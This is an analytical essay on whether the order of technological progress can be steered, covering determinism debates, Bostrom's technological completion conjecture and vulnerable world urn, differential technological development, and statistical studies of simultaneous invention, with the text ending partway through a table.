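# Can the Order of Technological Progress Be Steered? Determinism, Contingency and the Case of AI

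## What it means to say that technological progress is fixed or open

Technological determinism is the view that internal logic and competition set the path of technology, largely regardless of what people choose. The opposing idea is contingency, the degree to which an outcome would have differed had earlier choices or accidents been different. Economists, historians and sociologists have argued over the two for well over a century, and the argument now matters in practice because companies and governments are deciding how to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Steering technology means deliberately changing whether, when, in what order or in what form technologies arrive, and anyone who hopes to do so has to believe that at least part of the path is open.

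Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will end up with much the same technologies, arriving "in roughly the same order" and in much the same way, whatever choices it makes now. Mechanize, a company that works towards the full automation of the economy, published the piece. They liken humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers such as banning some technologies and pushing others will slow the water but not keep it from the valley floor.

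Determinists first point out that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, and nobody designed that dependency. They also point to simultaneous invention, in which two or more people independently make the same thing. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium.

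Barnett and his co-authors add that isolated societies also converge on similar inventions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids, currency and a concept of zero. Barnett's team infers that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Failed bans are another part of the case. Catholic monarchies could not contain the printing press, smugglers carried British machine designs abroad despite an export ban, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues address the obvious exceptions. They argue that countries could hold back nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job nearly as cheaply, whereas nuclear weapons had no such substitute and many countries built them. They set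 human cloning aside as too recent, since it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage.

Their last observation is about AI itself. From the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough compute (the calculation used to train or run an AI system) for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so on this account the invention took about two years once the prerequisites were in place. They expect AI agents that replace workers outright to arrive in the same way. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once, so they expect the robots to win out whether or not any particular company chooses to make them.

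Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but they think people cannot give up one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

### Two claims under one name

Writers use "determinism" for two independent claims. The first is that invention takes its own course, which people mostly follow rather than choose. The second is that the machines a society uses determine much of its social order. A historian could think that a country might easily have stuck to canals and never built railways, but that railways changed where people lived and worked wherever they were built. Another could think that railways were bound to come but that governments decided most of their social effects.

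Readers of the Mechanize essay have confused the claim that the path of technology is fixed with the claim that technology determines society. Keller's *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described "technodeterminist", takes the essay's main claim to be that technology determines societal outcomes. It defends a version of that claim, that how a society produces its goods largely predicts what kind of society it is. The essay encourages this reading, because its list of what the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common includes monarchs, hereditary nobles and standing armies as well as irrigation, and it concludes that both technological and social structures must emerge at given stages. But whether anyone can steer the order of technological progress depends only on the path of invention. Even strong evidence that the printing press transformed religion is not evidence that the press had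 to be invented when it was.

### Five things that can vary

"The same technologies in the same order in the same way" combines several claims, and some can be true while others are false. We can distinguish five of them using the steam engine, a running example in the economist Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967).

- Whether: would any society have learned to get motion out of steam at all?
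- When: Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven machine in antiquity, and an engine fit to run a mill came more than a thousand years later.
- Order: a useful engine needed large iron cylinders of tolerable accuracy, so a certain level of metalworking had to come first.
- Form: in Hero's machine, jets of steam spun a hollow ball, while James Watt and Matthew Boulton built engines in which steam drove a piston inside a cylinder.
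- Use: Hero's machine was an expensive toy, and the later engines powered factories.

A person can be a determinist about some of these and not others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the progress of AI inexorable in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, but says in the same passage that people can change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of how they release them to society: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He agrees with Barnett and colleagues about whether technologies will be developed, but disagrees with them about the order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless development effectively stops. It also concerns whether technologies will be developed,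 and leaves the other four open.

A capability is something a technology lets people do, and several different technologies might provide the same one. Flight, for example, is a capability that both balloons and aeroplanes provide. The claim that flight was inevitable is therefore much weaker than the claim that the aeroplane was.

Most of the practical interest is in the order. Differential technological development is the proposal to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and it cannot work if the order is already fixed. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, defends the proposal against Mechanize. In *Technocalvinism*, he accepts that some technologies depend on others, so nobody could have developed cyberdefence before the internet existed. But among technologies at a similar level, he sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before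 tools for defending them, just as nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. His claim covers only the near term and is compatible with much of what Barnett and colleagues say about the long run. The two sides disagree about the years before then, which may be the years that matter if a dangerous technology arrives before the protection against it.

### From Marx to the social constructivists

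Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. This is a claim about how technology affects people. Early in the twentieth century, the American economist Thorstein Veblen made a related claim, that working with machines instils its own habits of thought. Heilbroner, who used Marx's sentence as the epigraph to his essay, saw that if machines shape social history, there is a prior question of what determines how machines develop.

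Robert Heilbroner argued that the technology of production follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, no society reaches the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first living with electricity. He knew of no empirical studies of the question, but offered three pieces of suggestive evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. Second, technology makes no sudden leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example, or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. Third, he suggested that scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be able to do twenty-five or even fifty years ahead.

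Heilbroner's three kinds of evidence are weaker than they look, as he partly admitted. The absence of leaps shows that people cannot skip prerequisites, but inventions whose prerequisites are all in place could still arrive in many orders. He offered no test of predictability, and he cited a published catalogue of embarrassing forecasts. On simultaneity, he quotes a count from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan: 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight basic methods of geophysical prospecting, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Gilfillan's point was that inventions would not arrive in such clusters if each came about without a cause. The same figures suggest that people find many routes to a capability once they want it badly enough, which makes the form a technology takes look rather open.

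Heilbroner put more weight on two constraints that explain why technologies should follow a sequence at all. One is the stock of knowledge, since people can hardly build what nobody yet understands. The other is what he called the material competence of an age. Watt and Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder, and Charles Babbage's calculating machine failed because, in Heilbroner's phrase, it was "born too soon". A new machine also needs many other industries that can adapt their products to it, which depends on how specialised a society is and how much capital it has accumulated.

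Heilbroner then qualified his claim, limiting his sequence to societies that want to develop productive technology, which some do not. He also argued that the direction of advance responds to rewards. Manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts in France and then, independently, in England, but the system did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high labour costs and no guild traditions. In the terms above, Heilbroner was a determinist about order and much less of one about use. He ended by confining the problem to a period in which technical change had been unleashed while the agencies that might control it were "still rudimentary". If he was right, how fixed the path is depends partly on institutions that people can build.

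Ten years later the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why so many intelligent people felt that nobody was in charge. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) used the title phrase as a general label for all ideas that technology has slipped out of human control, and traced them through novelists, physicists and philosophers. The French writer Jacques Ellul argued that technique, meaning the totality of rational and efficient methods, had come to obey only its own laws. Martin Heidegger wrote that nobody could ever stop technological advance. The physicist Werner Heisenberg came closer to describing a mechanism. He argued that nations that combined natural and technical science grew dominant, so nations without that tradition had to adopt it. This is an early version of the argument from economic and military competition.

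Winner thought the idea was bizarre on its face but worth taking seriously as a symptom. He also saw that people could use it to avoid blame. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, pointed to runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. The economist Seymour Melman, whom Winner quotes, objected that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that theories of captivity to weapons draw attention away from the people deciding to build them. Drago makes a similar complaint about Mechanize. He thinks that talk of predestination excuses people from responsibility for what they choose to accelerate. This is a reason to be suspicious when people with something to build argue for determinism, but it has no bearing on whether determinism is true.

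Later sociologists challenged the idea that technology follows a set path. Their approach, social constructivism, explains a technology's form by what different groups wanted from it. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) describe the bicycle's development as a branching process of variation and selection. The usual history instead runs in a line from early machines through the high-wheeled penny-farthing, then known as the Ordinary, to the low, chain-driven safety bicycle, and treats all other designs as amusing dead ends. Around 1880, however, riders and makers saw a range of very different machines as serious rivals. Firms sold some of the modified high-wheelers that later histories dismiss as aberrations, while Lawson's Bicyclette, a key step in the linear history, failed commercially.

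Which variants survived depended on what people counted as a problem, and Pinch and Bijker hold that a problem exists only where some social group has it. Convention kept women off the Ordinary, so in 1885 a magazine's advice column told a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if it were her only way to get to church on a Sunday. Other people hated the machines and pushed sticks into the wheels. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the successful stages in the bicycle's development were not the only possible ones.

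Pinch and Bijker showed that the bicycle's form was still open to the people living through its development. They did not show that the bicycle might never have been invented, or that a different design, had it won in the 1880s, would have lasted. Heilbroner studied whole systems of power over centuries, while Pinch and Bijker studied one machine over a few decades, and much of the apparent contradiction between them comes from that difference in scale.

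Constructivists won the debate among scholars so thoroughly that "determinist" became mainly a term of criticism. In *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), Winner reported that historians and sociologists of technology found ideas of inevitability laughable. He gave the household refrigerator as an example, writing that it runs on an electric motor rather than gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades earlier. He also warned that if everyone believes a trend is inescapable, it probably will become so.

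Winner also criticized the constructivists, whose view had prevailed. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), quotes a later essay in which Winner grants that constructivist methods are good for reconstructing past choices but calls them "distinctly impotent" on questions facing people now. Zachary finds the same gap in the debate over AI, where scholars describe technology as something society shapes, while politicians such as the US senator Bernie Sanders, and many of the engineers, speak of AI as a force that acts on society and leaves people to adapt.

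### Why nobody can rerun history

Both camps face a difficulty that more scholarship cannot remove, because history has happened only once. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould illustrated the problem for evolution by imagining that we could rewind a tape of life on Earth to some distant point and replay it to see whether the same creatures appeared. He thought they would not. The equivalent for technology would be to restart the world in, say, 1750 many times with small differences, and record in each run whether steam power appeared, when, after which other technologies, in what form and for what purpose. If nearly every run gave the same order, determinism about order would be correct. If the order held but the dates varied, people could change when technologies arrive and little else.

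Technological history has happened only once, so the sequence that occurred tends to look like the only one possible. Pinch and Bijker call this "retrospective distortion", and Heilbroner conceded that people reasoning about technical sequences easily mistake "after" for "because of". Drago adds that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable, because no history could count against it if every abandoned technology must have lacked a decisive advantage and every late one was merely delayed. This objection holds unless determinists say in advance which capabilities they mean and how long a delay they would accept.

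Researchers can't rerun history, so they use partial substitutes, each with its own flaw. Two inventors who reach the same result independently are a little like two runs, but they usually read the same books and sell into the same markets. Societies that developed apart for thousands of years are closer to separate histories, but there are few of them, and they had different animals, metals and crops. Experimenters can start many groups of people from the same point and watch them diverge, which is a real rerun but on a very small scale.

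Economic historians study close races between rival designs and ask whether an early accident decided the winner. To answer, they have to guess how the losing design would have developed. Knowing which technologies depend on others rules out some orders of development, but it doesn't show which of the remaining orders people would have taken. The history of AI is recent enough that participants can still say what they nearly did, though their recollections are biased towards what happened.

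Attempts to restrain or steer technology come closest to the practical question because someone did intervene, but they lack a baseline for comparison. Barnett and colleagues count the American restrictions on encryption as a failure because they collapsed within five years. To know what the restrictions achieved while they lasted, we would also need an estimate of how quickly encryption would have spread without them.

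## The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological work does "not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He offered this as a bolder version of the expectation that people will obtain most such capabilities in the long run. A single permanent exception would disprove the conjecture but not the milder expectation. The conjecture is much weaker than the view of Barnett and colleagues, who expect technologies to arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose. Someone who thinks people can change the order can still accept Bostrom's conjecture.

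### What the conjecture covers

The claim applies only if development does not effectively cease, so it does not cover a world in which humanity dies out or stops inventing. Bostrom sets no threshold for "effectively", but a few hobbyists tinkering without result would presumably not count as continued development. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014), a later talk, puts the condition more loosely as "unless civilization collapses", which overlooks the chance that a stable society might stop inventing.

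A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. This rules out perpetual motion machines. To identify possible technologies, Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses computer simulation and established physics to study systems that nobody can yet build. The method may show that a capability is possible, but not when it will be developed.

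The conjecture is about capabilities, so it could hold even if people never built particular devices. Bostrom does not define "basic" or "important", yet the claim depends on both words. *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, omits them and has humanity obtaining every capability that physics allows. That version is almost certainly false, because physics presumably allows endless trivial variations, such as a machine that peels pears while playing a particular waltz, and people will never develop them all.

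Bostrom's conjecture assumes that technology can provide only a limited set of basic capabilities. He compares this set to a box with a large but finite volume, and research to sand poured into it. How people pour the sand determines where piles build up and how fast, but if they keep pouring, the box eventually fills.

### Why neglected capabilities might arrive anyway

Bostrom gave two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible capability might be too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop some capability but never do so, even though research in general continued.

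Bostrom argues against permanent difficulty in the same essay, while discussing whether technology might level off for good. If a goal takes many hard steps, each feasible on its own, people only need more time. A permanent barrier would require systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could develop them by trial and error or by testing the parts separately. Bostrom doubts that such barriers would block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all at once. That is enough for his purpose there, since any one of them might transform human life. But it supports the conjecture less, because a single important capability blocked by such a barrier would refute it.

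His argument about neglect is more direct. Funders can bring some capabilities forward by favouring one line of research over another, but he expects people to obtain the others eventually. They may reach a neglected capability through work on something else, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. Suppose a project would take a thousand researchers ten years today, and so need a government's support. After a century of progress elsewhere, one interested researcher might be able to complete it in a month.

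This argument is most convincing when a technology is difficult because tools and knowledge are missing, and weaker when it requires large amounts of material or energy, which better understanding can reduce only so far.

### Completion without a fixed order

The conjecture leaves open when and in what order technologies appear, what form they take and how people use them. Bostrom even allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a very different time and place, or not at all, with inventions arriving slowly instead. There might also be forks where people could take either path and end up with quite different technological systems. All of this conflicts with Heilbroner's view that technology advances along a single path.

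The two positions can look alike because both make the distant future seem settled. Bostrom remarks elsewhere in the essay that we may be sure a traveller will have arrived after five hours without having any idea where she will be after one. Knowing her destination gives us little information about her route. Similarly, even a good argument that people were bound to invent the telephone eventually does not show that they had to invent it after the telegraph.

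### Why the order could matter if everything arrives

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why the order in which capabilities arrive matters even if humanity will have all the important ones in the end. He pictures invention as pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

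His main example starts in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fortunately, an atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

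Bostrom asks what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had required only some metal, some glass and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. After a few explosions, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live under harsh surveillance without electricity or glass.

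In this story, a period of vulnerability begins when someone discovers the easy method. It ends when people can affordably prevent nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when they lose the ability to make the bombs. If no defence is possible and people keep that ability, the period never ends. Where a defence is possible, the conjecture implies that people will eventually have both the weapon and the defence, but the order in which they get them determines whether, and for how long, they have only the weapon.

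We can see the effect in an illustration with invented numbers. A hazard needs 100 units of research and its safeguard needs 150, and each gets 10 units a year. The hazard arrives in year 10 and the safeguard in year 15, so people live with the hazard unprotected for five years. Now suppose that funders move 4 units a year from the hazard to the safeguard. The safeguard, with 14 units a year, arrives in year 10.7. The hazard, with 6, arrives in year 16.7. The conjecture holds in both worlds, since both technologies arrive in each, but in the second world the protection is there first. Smaller shifts also help:

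| Units moved each year | Hazard arrives (year) | Safeguard arrives (year) | Years unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 13.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 0 |

If each unprotected year carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving a single unit would cut the total chance from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, without changing which technology came first. This assumes that funders can tell the hazard from the safeguard and that neither depends on the other. If researchers had to build the hazard before they could design the safeguard, moving money would achieve much less.

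This arithmetic also bears on a common excuse for working on dangerous technology, that somebody else will develop it anyway. Bostrom replies that each developer has at least some effect on the date. If a scientist's work made no difference to when a discovery came, it would be a waste of time and the scientist should stop for that reason. Even a month's difference could matter if the technology is dangerous every month until a defence exists.

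The date a technology arrives also determines what kind of society receives it. If civilisation is gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions, it is better for the riskiest ones to come late. Bostrom thinks differential technological development can help by gaining a little time, but is not a solution on its own where attack keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

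Even if the order of technologies matters, the best order may be unclear. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom compared nanotechnology (tiny engineered machines that terrorists or armies might turn into weapons) with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at practically all intellectual work). He reasoned that if the completion conjecture is true, people will have to face both dangers and can choose only the order. On this argument, superintelligence should come first because it could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the other way round. This was one step in a chain of arguments meant to show how often such conclusions reverse, and the next step favoured working with nanotechnologists instead of opposing their funding.

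In a 2002 paper, Bostrom had made the same case for getting superintelligence early. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds the reasoning "not obvious at all", because a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He adds that more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence in 2002, and that the reverse is now true, so opinions about what counts as protective have also changed.

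### Criticism of the urn

As Bostrom admits, the simple urn cannot support any advice about order, because nobody can choose to draw the safeguards first if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise. He therefore suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and tying some together so that drawing one pulls out others. He also makes the urn a tall tube, since people can reach some technologies only after others, and replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in for wealth, fame and citations.

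The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom still treats invention as essentially random, and so focuses mostly on policing dangerous technologies once they exist. Ćirković wants researchers to map the technology tree, a diagram linking each technology to the earlier ones it needs, so that they can find what Bostrom calls black balls in advance and presumably not develop them.

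He also attacks Bostrom's claim that giving up technology in general "looks exceedingly unpromising". He compares this to repairing a car, which looks just as hopeless to an owner who does not know how its thousands of parts fit together but is routine for a mechanic who does.

The comparison only partly fits Bostrom's view. He was talking about stopping almost all inventive activity, which he considered unrealistic and so harmful that it would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He does favour giving up particular lines of work. Laser isotope separation, for example, might make it easier to produce uranium for weapons, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth the risk. Ideally he would like uranium enrichment technology to go backwards, but he considers a slower advance more realistic.

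Ćirković and Bostrom do disagree about the very long run. If people could map technologies well enough to identify an important but dangerous capability, and then leave it undeveloped forever while other research continued, the completion conjecture would be false. Ćirković does not show that anyone can draw such a map. He cites experts who wrongly called things impossible, such as Auguste Comte, who said we could never learn what distant stars are made of, but he concedes that their mistakes do not prove that this problem can be solved.

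In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023), like Ćirković, doubts that dangerous inventions usually turn up by chance. Even over billions of years, random processes on Earth have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the physics can search where dangerous ones are likely. So the fact that no easily caused catastrophe has happened by accident does not show that none is possible. Nielsen also points out that the laws of physics alone do not determine what is dangerous. Whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already respond to it. In terms of the urn, a ball might be black if drawn before a vaccine and grey if drawn afterwards.

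### Where the conjecture could fail

Humanity would never gain some capabilities if technological development stopped permanently. Extinction would stop it, but a lesser disaster would probably only delay it. Past collapses were all local, and Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people could survive without ever being able to rebuild.

A deliberate halt would have to overcome the present momentum of research, stop every country and underground movement from continuing, and last for tens of thousands of years or more. No government has lasted that long, and real cases of restraint have been far shorter. Still, Bostrom grants that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance might choose to preserve the status quo. That would not refute the conjecture, which applies only if technological development does not effectively stop.

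A regime that permanently banned one capability while allowing all others would be a bigger problem for the conjecture. Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them, though he leaves open whether the benefits would be worth the dangers. A world with those powers could also enforce such a ban. People would then go on inventing without ever obtaining the banned capability, and Bostrom said that this kind of permanent neglect would refute the conjecture.

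A technology might also remain undeveloped forever without a ban, because nobody wants to pay for it. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen answers that commercial potential is not intrinsic to a technology. He thinks it plausible that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them, or at least delayed them considerably. The conjecture requires that general progress eventually lowers such costs faster than opposition raises them.

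Other capabilities may have no buyers, and Bostrom could reply that a capability nobody ever wants is not important. But if a capability counts as important only when somebody will eventually want it enough to develop it, the conjecture becomes nearly true by definition, and Bostrom insists that it is not a tautology.

A different worry is that "eventually" may be too far away to matter. Bostrom asks people who doubt that anyone will ever develop some difficult technology whether they would still doubt it over 50 years, 200 years or 10,000 years. A longer period makes the conjecture easier to believe but less useful for deciding what to do now. If a treaty kept a terrible weapon from being developed for 300 years, the conjecture could still be true, but about ten generations would have lived without the weapon. The conjecture alone therefore doesn't show that delay is futile.

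The conjecture also seems hard to refute by observation. A missing capability may still be developed. If research has stopped, the conjecture's condition that research continues no longer holds, and if physicists prove a capability impossible, the conjecture never covered it. Drago's complaint that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable applies here too, although Bostrom called his claim a conjecture and invited readers who found it only roughly right to look for exceptions.

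Researchers can, however, test Bostrom's reason for believing the conjecture. They could list capabilities that experts once judged feasible but funders neglected, and check whether people later obtained them indirectly or at far lower cost. If people often left cheap and useful capabilities undeveloped for centuries, his argument from tiny efforts would be weaker, because low cost would not be enough to make someone develop them.

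## Catalogues of simultaneous invention

Bostrom expects people to reach neglected capabilities because somebody will eventually find them easy enough to pursue. Lists of simultaneous inventions are the oldest evidence that inventions do not have to wait for one particular person. Sociologists call such inventions multiples, and they call a discovery a singleton if they know of only one person or group who made it. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, defines multiples as cases in which scientists or inventors independently, and often simultaneously, express a similar theory, form, model or invention. Much of the argument about the lists is over how broadly to interpret "similar" and "independently".

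### How scholars compiled the lists

The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of simultaneous inventions, with 148 cases, in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know in advance what it will be.

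The sociologist Robert Merton returned to the subject forty years later. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes how he and Elinor Barber closely examined 264 multiple discoveries. In a 1961 paper he had divided them into 179 doublets (discoveries with two independent discoverers), 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets and 17 discoveries made by five or more people. He thought these were a selection from thousands of such cases in the history of science. He also pointed out that the idea was itself a multiple, noticed by many people including Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

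Merton and Barber found that scientists had fought over priority in 92 per cent of the multiples from before 1700, but in only 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton suggested that disputes declined because scientists had come to expect rivals. Another possible reason is that historians know about many early multiples only because somebody quarrelled over them, in which case the list omits early ones that caused no dispute.

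Patents are supposed to reward people for inventions that others would not have made, so they make little sense when others were about to make the same invention. With this problem in mind, the legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011) examined fifteen celebrated technologies, from the steam engine to the laser, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He concluded that nearly all came from simultaneous invention, gradual improvement by many people, or both.

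Simultaneous invention is different from gradual improvement by a series of people. The telegraph is a clear case of the first. The US Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three rivals had invented theirs so nearly at once that none could have copied another. The aeroplane is mostly a case of the second. The Wright brothers wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 for everything it had on flight, then added a way of warping the wings and turning the rudder together to keep the machine stable. A chain of contributors like this suggests that nobody leaps far ahead of existing knowledge, but it does not show that anyone else was about to make the same advance.

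Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, used a broader rule in a more recent count of major inventions, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He includes cases where several people made serious efforts and only one succeeded, provided the others were working from a concept that could plausibly have worked. Ammonia counts because Wilhelm Ostwald had also tried high pressure and metal catalysts, although only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch managed to synthesise it on an industrial scale. This rule measures how many people were looking in the right place, but those who failed might never have succeeded.

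The largest attempt replaces historians' reading with citation data. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, started from more than 40 million journal articles and looked for papers that had pushed an older paper aside. They used a measure called the disruption index. For any paper, count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (Nᵢ), those that cite both (Nⱼ), and those that cite only its references (Nₖ). The index is

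D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

The score approaches 1 when later scientists cite the new paper and stop citing the work it built on. A hypothetical paper with 80, 10 and 10 citations of the three kinds scores 0.7. Li and his co-authors argue that a high score means the paper has displaced its own most-cited reference. If several papers displaced the same reference, they count as a multiple. The team applied this test to 12,564 disruptive papers with at least 100 citations each.

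In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix displaced an incorrect model of DNA by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, and so, on this test, did a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. They call Franklin and Gosling's proposal independent. But Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model, and the citations do not show this.

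### Bell, Gray and the telephone

The telephone appears on almost every list. Bell's lawyer reached the patent office a few hours before Gray's on 14 February 1876, according to a passage from Potter that (Roughly) Daily (2025) reproduces. Gray's document was a caveat rather than a full patent application. A caveat entitled an inventor to be told if anyone else applied to patent the same thing.

The telephones of Bell and Gray both made an electric current rise and fall in the same pattern as the air vibrations of a voice. They did this in different ways, although people often describe the two instruments as nearly identical. In the instrument Bell drew, the voice shook a membrane carrying a piece of iron in front of an electromagnet, and this movement generated the current. In Gray's, the voice moved a rod that dipped into a liquid, changing the resistance of a battery-powered circuit. Both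 inventors used an electromagnet at the far end to turn the current back into sound, and Lemley judges that Gray's receiver worked better than Bell's.

Bell had not yet made his telephone work when his lawyer filed the patent application. He succeeded in March 1876 with a liquid transmitter much like the one in Gray's caveat, and some writers have long suspected that he had learned what the caveat contained. If so, this famous case of simultaneous invention was not fully independent. Bell's defenders reply that he had already thought of varying the resistance.

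Other claimants included Philipp Reis, who had built a transmitter in Germany in 1860, and Thomas Edison, who was experimenting with variable currents. When the dispute reached the Supreme Court, three of the seven justices thought that Daniel Drawbaugh had invented the telephone before Bell. The majority upheld Bell's patent, which covered any device that transmitted sound through electrical undulations of this kind, whatever mechanism it used.

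The case is good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell, and it suggests that the telephone's form was somewhat open, at least at first. But Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire at once, and Bell titled his patent "Improvement in Telegraphy". They arrived at the telephone at about the same time because a large and profitable telegraph industry had led them to work on related problems.

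### Singletons and luck

Merton held that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation", as quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014). On this view, most singletons would have been multiples if somebody's announcement had not stopped others from finishing the same work. Merton argued that scientists would hardly worry about priority unless they expected someone else to make the same discovery, which the historian John Hedley Brooke considers one of his more plausible arguments. Darwin, for example, worried about priority, and Alfred Russel Wallace did nearly beat him.

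Merton thought genius did make a difference. In his account, other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but it would have taken a considerable number of people to make them all. Presumably it would also have taken longer.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that multiples might be mostly luck. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching up to grab one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some men grab the same apple, and some apples are left hanging. Each man has a 1 in 1,000 chance of grabbing a particular apple, so the chance that all thousand miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

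Statisticians call the resulting pattern a Poisson distribution. It applies when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. If λ is the average number of discoverers per discovery, the chance that exactly k people make a given discovery is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is k multiplied by every whole number below it. Two values of λ give very different worlds:

| Average discoverers per discovery | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
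|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If the average is 3, Merton is right that singletons are the exception, and people miss very little. If the average is 1, 42 per cent of the discoveries made would still be multiples, but people would have missed more than a third of what they could have found. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with a great deal of contingency.

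"Nobody makes it" here means that nobody makes it during the period in question. If independent discoverers of something turn up at a steady average of one per decade, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody has found it after ten years and a 5 per cent chance after thirty. A discovery that is uncertain within a decade can therefore be almost certain within a generation. This is why the lists fit Bostrom's conjecture, which sets no deadline, better than they fit a claim about dates.

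Price compared his apples with Merton's cases. A thousand possible discoveries with an average of one discoverer each would give these numbers:

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

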